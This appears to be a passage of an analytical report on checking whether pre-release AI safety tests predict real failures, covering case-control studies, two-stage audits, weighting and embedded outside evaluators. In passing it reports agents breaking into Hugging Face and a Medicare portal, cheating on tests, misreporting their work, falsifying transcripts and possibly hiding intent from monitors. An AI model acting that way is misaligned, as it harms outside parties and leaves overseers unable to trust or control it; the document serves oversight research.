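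### Comparing failures with failures that did not happen

Investigators who start from an incident and look back for warnings will often find some. To learn whether those warnings predict failure, they must also look for them where no failure followed. Medical researchers make this kind of comparison with a *case-control study*, which compares people who have a disease (the cases) with similar people who don't (the controls). In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that 647 of 649 men with lung cancer were smokers. That figure alone was weak evidence of a link, because 622 of 649 male patients without lung cancer smoked too. But only 2 of the cases were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the controls, and this difference suggested a link between smoking and lung cancer.

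For language models, a case could be one kind of failure that a particular model later showed. A control would be a failure that didn't occur although the model had a similar opportunity. Suppose researchers collect 20 cases and 60 controls and look up the pre-release test results for each:

| | Failure occurred | Failure did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Tests had given a warning | 14 | 12 |
| Tests had given no warning | 6 | 48 |
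| Total | 20 | 60 |

The tests warned of 70% of the failures and gave false alarms for 20% of the controls. From the incidents alone, the researchers would know only the first figure. The incident record would be the same if the tests had also given warnings for 42 of the 60 controls (70%), but the tests would then be useless, because warnings would be as common without a failure as with one.

Even the full table doesn't show how often a warning comes true. In this sample, 14 of 26 warnings did, or 54%, but only because the researchers chose three controls for every case. If 1% of possible failures occur, about 3% of warnings will come true.

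The controls must be models that had similar tools, access and amounts of use to the cases, and someone must have searched them just as hard for failures. METR's own tests might supply some controls, since METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. But runs without internet access would be poor controls for the AISI case. The researchers also shouldn't match on what the test measures, because if each case and its control had the same cheating rate, cheating couldn't predict which one failed.

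Whoever decides whether an old test result counts as a warning should not know which failures later occurred. A colleague can *blind* the records by removing names, dates and later events, and the group can agree in advance on what counts as a warning, such as a rate twice the previous model's. Blinding will be difficult for the Hugging Face case because any specialist would recognize it. A grader model trained before July 2026 might do better if it can't search the web.

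The larger obstacle is that there are only six cases: Hugging Face, Anthropic's three incidents, the AISI case and the Medicare break-in. Even if tests had given a warning before all six, the true share of such failures preceded by a warning could be as low as 61% at the usual 95% confidence level. This assumes the cases are independent, which is doubtful because several involve models from the same company.

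### Hindsight bias

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result gave the British about a one-in-three chance of winning. Those he had told that the British won put the chance at more than half, even though he asked them to judge it from the rest of the account.

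The same distortion could affect how we judge the June 27 alert. Axios wrote that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the company's blog post on the same day says "should have". Choosing between the two verbs would require knowing what else the responders were dealing with and how many similar alerts had come to nothing. If they handled 200 such alerts a year and one came before a serious attack, stopping the test every time would mean 199 needless stops, which might still be worthwhile. The June alert also looks stronger than a routine one, because responders had already traced it to agents using an unauthorized message board.

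OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack. But it had also used the investigation's findings to make its monitors better at detecting this type of behavior. If it tested the improved monitors, the result partly measures how well they detect a case that was used to improve them. False alarms also matter, because for the most severe alerts OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

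### What a few cases can teach

The case for studying a few incidents in depth is that counts don't explain causes. Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which traces a chain from an organization's decisions to the final error. They look for the causes of an AI agent's failures in how developers built it, the circumstances of its task, and its mistakes of perception or reasoning. One of their examples is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had combined to cause the problem. A count of flattering replies would have shown the increase but not this possible explanation.

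The objection to case studies is that one incident with many possible causes will fit many explanations. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But agents had also learned to cheat in training, and the usual safeguards were missing, so another investigator could emphasize those factors instead. Even the agents' motive is uncertain. OpenAI calls their attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the test's scoring worked.

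The records were hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they estimate that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later supplied a much larger set from agents that had used the message board. This selection was sensible for reconstructing the attack, but it left out the many agents that never used the board. An investigator would need their transcripts to learn why the other agents did use it.

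OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This is much better evidence than an agent's remark that its task seemed impossible, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Agents probably also worked longer on the unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that longer work made them more likely to use the board. In the AISI case, a faulty prompt made some agents think they had no legitimate solution, but others broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task.

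Experiments can distinguish between such explanations by changing one condition at a time, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they restaged the AISI attack. OpenAI could run the same model in a sealed copy of its test environment, giving some agents impossible tasks and others solvable ones, all with the same time limit. If both groups tried to break out equally often, impossible tasks would be a poor explanation for the attack.

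## What evidence can be gathered at today's scale

Investigators rely on single incidents when severe failures are too few to count, but on the largest services even very rare failures can happen many times. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 120 times a week. The true number is probably higher, because one conversation a week is a low estimate. People query language models billions of times a day, according to Angell and colleagues.

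A random audit of one million conversations would probably miss all 120 failures. It would contain 0.1 of them on average, and the chance of finding at least one is just under 10%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need to audit 30 million conversations, or 2.5% of the week's total. She has that many on her servers, but grading them would take people a million hours at two minutes each. If a language model could grade them for one cent each, it would cost $300,000, and people would still have to check its false alarms.

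### Auditing in two stages

A developer can avoid most of that work by running an automatic screen that uses little compute over all the conversations and having people read a sample of what it flags. Suppose 100 million conversations contain 100 failures. The screen flags 0.1% of the conversations, including 90 of the failures. People then read a tenth of the flagged conversations, plus 100,000 unflagged ones to check for failures the screen missed.

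| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 99.9 million |
| True failures | 90 | 10 |
| Conversations people read | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures they find, on average | 9 | 0.01 |
| Reading time | 333 hours | 3,333 hours |
| Weight of each failure found | 10 | 999 |

The readers should find about nine failures in the screened conversations. That is about 80 times the 0.11 they could expect to find in 110,000 conversations drawn at random from all 100 million.

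*Inverse-probability weighting* turns these findings into an estimate for all 100 million conversations. Each failure counts as 1 divided by the chance that the audit would have included it. Each flagged conversation had a 1 in 10 chance of being included, so the nine failures found among them count as 90. Because this estimate is based on only nine cases, the true number among the flagged conversations could be from about 40 to 170.

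The uncertainty about the unflagged conversations is much larger. If people read 100,000 of them and found no failures, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 by the rule of three, or about 3,000 missed failures. Reading all the flagged conversations would establish that they contain exactly 90 failures, but the upper limit on the total would stay above 3,000. To get the limit on missed failures down to 100, people would have to read 3 million unflagged conversations, which would take 100,000 hours.

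The weighted estimate is also unstable. In 99 of 100 such audits, the readers would find none of the ten missed failures, and the estimate would be about 90. In the other, they would find one, which would count as 999 and raise the estimate to nearly 1,100. The average over many audits is the correct 100, but the developer does only one audit.

She can improve her chances of finding a missed failure by reading more of the conversations that the screen almost flagged. Suppose a million of these borderline conversations contain eight of the ten missed failures. If she spends half of her unflagged reading on them, she has about a 1 in 3 chance of finding at least one of the eight. But that leaves only 50,000 readings for the other 98.9 million conversations, so the upper limit on missed failures among those rises to about 5,900.

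Planting known failures takes less work and can also show how many failures the screen misses. Suppose the developer adds 200 conversations with confirmed failures to a copy of the logs, and the screen catches 180. Its sensitivity is then about 90%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 93%. If people have found 90 real failures by reading everything the screen flagged, she can estimate that it missed between 6 and 16 more. That range is much narrower than "up to 3,000", but it assumes that the planted failures resemble the real ones. If the logs also contain 500 failures written in a code that the screen can't detect, the planted failures won't reveal them. The random sample could, but it would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one.

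### What can be checked at each frequency

How often a failure happens determines which of the four claims a developer can check about a test. For comparisons of two models, the table below gives the amount of data needed if one model fails twice as often as the other and failures are independent.

| Frequency of the failure | Claims the developer can check | Method | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
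| More than 1 in 100,000 turns | The failure is possible, which model fails more, whether the rate rises or falls, and the rate itself | Replay before release, then grade a random sample of real use | At most 2.3 million turns per model to compare two models, or 10 million to measure a rate to within about 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | The same four, but the rate only roughly, and only with a good estimate of what the screen misses | Two-stage audit with planted failures | 2.3 million to 230 million screened turns per model |
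| Less than 1 in 10 million | The failure is possible, and sometimes that a forecast rate was too low | Screen all traffic and investigate every serious case | More than 230 million turns per model to compare two models, and 23 billion at 1 in 1 billion |
| Never observed in use | That the failure can happen in a test, and sometimes that a forecast rate was too high | Adversarial tests, precursors and large clean samples | 30 million clean turns to rule out 1 in 10 million, or 3 billion to rule out 1 in 1 billion |

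The replay study by Williams and colleagues belongs almost entirely in the top row. All 20 of GPT-5.4's observed rates were above 2 per 100,000 turns. The study is therefore good evidence about fairly common failures, but its GPT-5.4 results don't show how well anyone can forecast a failure that occurs once in a million turns.

For rarer failures, an audit can more easily show that a forecast was too low than that it was too high. In the two-stage example, the readers found enough failures to rule out a forecast of 10 per 100 million conversations. But they couldn't rule out a forecast of 1,000, because the screen might have missed that many. Catching low forecasts is useful for safety, since underestimating failures is usually more dangerous than overestimating them.

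Comparing two models is easier than estimating a failure rate, because the developer can ignore missed failures if the screen misses the same share from both models. But that share may differ for a new model. Suppose the old model fails 100 times and the new one 200 times, each in 100 million conversations. If the new model words its failures differently, the screen might catch 90 from each, and the audit would show no difference. The developer should therefore plant failures written by each model to check what share the screen catches.

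### Long agent tasks

Agents need a separate calculation because they do fewer tasks than chatbots have conversations, and each task takes much longer to check. Suppose a company's agents do a million tasks a week. A failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks would happen about once every ten weeks. The company would need more than four years to expect 23 such failures from the safer of two models, which is enough to detect a twofold difference between them.

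If a person needs half an hour to read a long task, a screen that flags 0.1% of tasks would produce 500 hours of reading a week. A company could read all the flagged tasks. But reading 10,000 unflagged tasks would take another 5,000 hours, and even if none contained a failure, the screen could still be missing as many as 300 failures a week.

Replays are also harder, because a single agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Williams and colleagues drew their 120,000 coding tasks only from those for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. The original record also helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, as it may well do in a new kind of misconduct. A developer could make more tasks suitable for replay by saving the full state of a random sample of tasks as they run.

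Some agent failures leave traces that a program can check exactly. For example, an agent that connects to a forbidden server creates a record of the connection, whereas a chatbot's lie about a train time looks like any other sentence. The company can search the records of every task instead of a sample, with few false alarms. These records are more reliable than the agent's own account of its work, since agents sometimes misreport what they did. But the search would miss an agent that sent stolen data through an approved service, so people would still have to read some tasks.

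These searches work only if somebody runs them. OpenAI found the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal by reviewing old agent runs, many weeks after it happened. For severe failures, keeping complete records of agents' actions may matter more than choosing the best sampling method, because nobody can count failures that weren't recorded.

### Who has access to the evidence

Developers hold nearly all the production traffic, but they can't audit all of it. Inverse-probability weighting works only if every conversation has some chance of being read. OpenAI's replay study excluded temporary chats and business customers, so weighting could not correct for their absence. Suppose 20% of conversations cannot be audited and fail 10 times per million, while the rest fail once per million. The true rate is 2.8 per million, but a perfect audit of the available conversations would find a rate of 1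 per million.

Outsiders have had to take developers' word for such figures. Partly for this reason, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Both had started by late November. The table shows the work described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

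| Company | Evaluator | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, at an early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
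| OpenAI | METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

None of these projects audits public conversations. According to CNA, METR's staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data. A shorter CNA version of the story, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data only as something Anthropic may remove from published reports. If the longer version is right, METR can examine how Anthropic makes its forecasts but can't count the failures itself.

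The first assessments at OpenAI concentrate on training and internal use, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for this focus, arguing that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. But evaluators can't tell how often a released model fails from studying training alone.

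Transluce's project comes closest to checking predictive validity. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They may find behaviors that the tests miss. To learn whether the tests predict failures in use, they would also have to compare the results with counts of failures in real conversations. METR's work on monitoring could help with those counts, since an audit depends on knowing what a monitor misses.

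Critics say OpenAI hasn't kept its September promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

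Access to conversations matters more than access to staff messages for checking a forecast. An evaluator with a random sample, a fixed grader and the sealed forecast could do most of the calculation without interviewing anyone. But she would need to ask employees which conversations were missing from the sample and whether anyone had changed a filter halfway through. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

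#### Privacy and conflicts of interest

Raw conversations can include medical details, confessions and company secrets, so there are good reasons to keep outsiders away from them. An outside evaluator doesn't need to read most of them. She could write the grader's instructions, and the developer could run the grader on the full logs. The developer would then give her only the counts and a small random sample with personal details removed, which she would read in a secure room.

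The evaluator would still have to trust that the logs were complete. She could test this by having a few hundred conversations from ordinary accounts and later checking whether the logs included them all. This would expose a developer who deleted conversations at random, but probably not one who deleted only the worst failures. She could catch such selective deletion only if some of her conversations contained failures.

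Conflicts of interest are harder to remove, because developers choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

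Control over publication may matter even more than money. CNA notes that Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, the company can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. SecureBio, which has a lower level of access, needs approval to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the team's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. That right is valuable because readers can't judge a clean result without knowing what the evaluator couldn't examine.

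A single evaluator working at several companies could also apply the same measurement to competitors, which no developer can do. METR tried a version of this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The report covers risks from agents that the companies use themselves and doesn't compare failure rates in public use, but it shows that four competitors were willing to give the same outside evaluator access to their models.

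#### Regulators and outsiders

Regulators could require evidence that companies won't volunteer. The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models already require some companies to monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither document specifies how to analyze the data. A regulator could specify a random sample, a fixed grader and a check for missed failures.

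Mengesha and colleagues also propose a rule that the analyst should give no estimate if experts can't agree or if their plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. The range for the two-stage audit runs from about 40 failures to a little over 3,000, so the rule would narrowly allow an estimate. If people had read only 50,000 unflagged conversations, the upper limit would have been about 6,000, and the rule would have required the analyst to abstain.

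Lawsuits may also produce some of the evidence. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Calculating a rate from that count would require the number of agent runs, which the state could request in the lawsuit.

Outsiders can replay public conversations. The WildChat collection has a million, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of any failure that occurs more than 3 times per million replies. Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000, so their limit was about 30 per million. Within each kind of failure, they ranked five OpenAI models by their WildChat rates and by their real rates, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. This is better evidence than their overall correlation, because mixing common and rare failures can't inflate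 it.

WildChat forecasts had errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure tied to tools and long tasks as for the others. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses. An outsider who calls a model directly may not have those systems and could get different rates. When Sheahan and Carroll compared models from several companies, they used an OpenAI model as the judge, which might favor OpenAI's models. They repeated the test with an older OpenAI judge and got almost the same ranking, but both judges could share that preference.

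### What a validation report should contain

Whoever has access, other people can check the result only if the report gives enough detail. A credible one would contain at least six things:

1. **Sealed forecasts.** The developer files a rate and a range for each failure before release, along with the setup they apply to.
2. **Fixed graders.** The same grader labels outputs before and after release, and people recheck its accuracy each time, because Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. A grader that relies on that reasoning would then miss more failures even though nobody had changed it.
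3. **Stated exposure.** The report says how many turns, conversations or tasks it covers and which ones it leaves out. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a form of question that makes this explicit, which asks how many harmful events occur in a given period among a defined group with a defined opportunity for harm. For example, among coding tasks in which a user asks for a test to be run, in how many per week does the model falsely claim to have run it?
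4. **Missed failures.** The report gives the number of unflagged conversations that people read, the share of planted failures that the screen caught, and the resulting upper limit.
5. **False alarms.** It gives the number of conversations that the screen flagged, how many people read, how many they confirmed, and how often two readers disagreed.
6. **Published errors.** It compares every forecast with the outcome, including the worst ones, and with the simple guess that nothing would change.

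The last item needs a rule for failures that never occurred, because the ratio of a forecast to zero is undefined. Williams and colleagues add half a failure to each count and one turn to each total, so no failures in 700,000 turns gives a rate of about 0.07 per 100,000. A forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 would be scored as 10 times too high, although the real rate might be anything up to about 0.4. The report should therefore print the raw counts beside the factors.

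The replay study includes most of these items, but its rates are based on the graders' counts, uncorrected for what the graders missed or wrongly flagged. Williams and colleagues recommend that system cards include both forecasts and their later validation.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards so far contain more forecasting than validation. The cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra all include estimates from replays, but the GPT-5.6 card doesn't score the GPT-5.5 forecasts. Anthropic's risk reports take a different approach, and METR has reviewed several of them over the past year. Outside reviewers can find weak reasoning in a risk report before anything goes wrong, but their reviews can't replace comparing a forecast with what happened.
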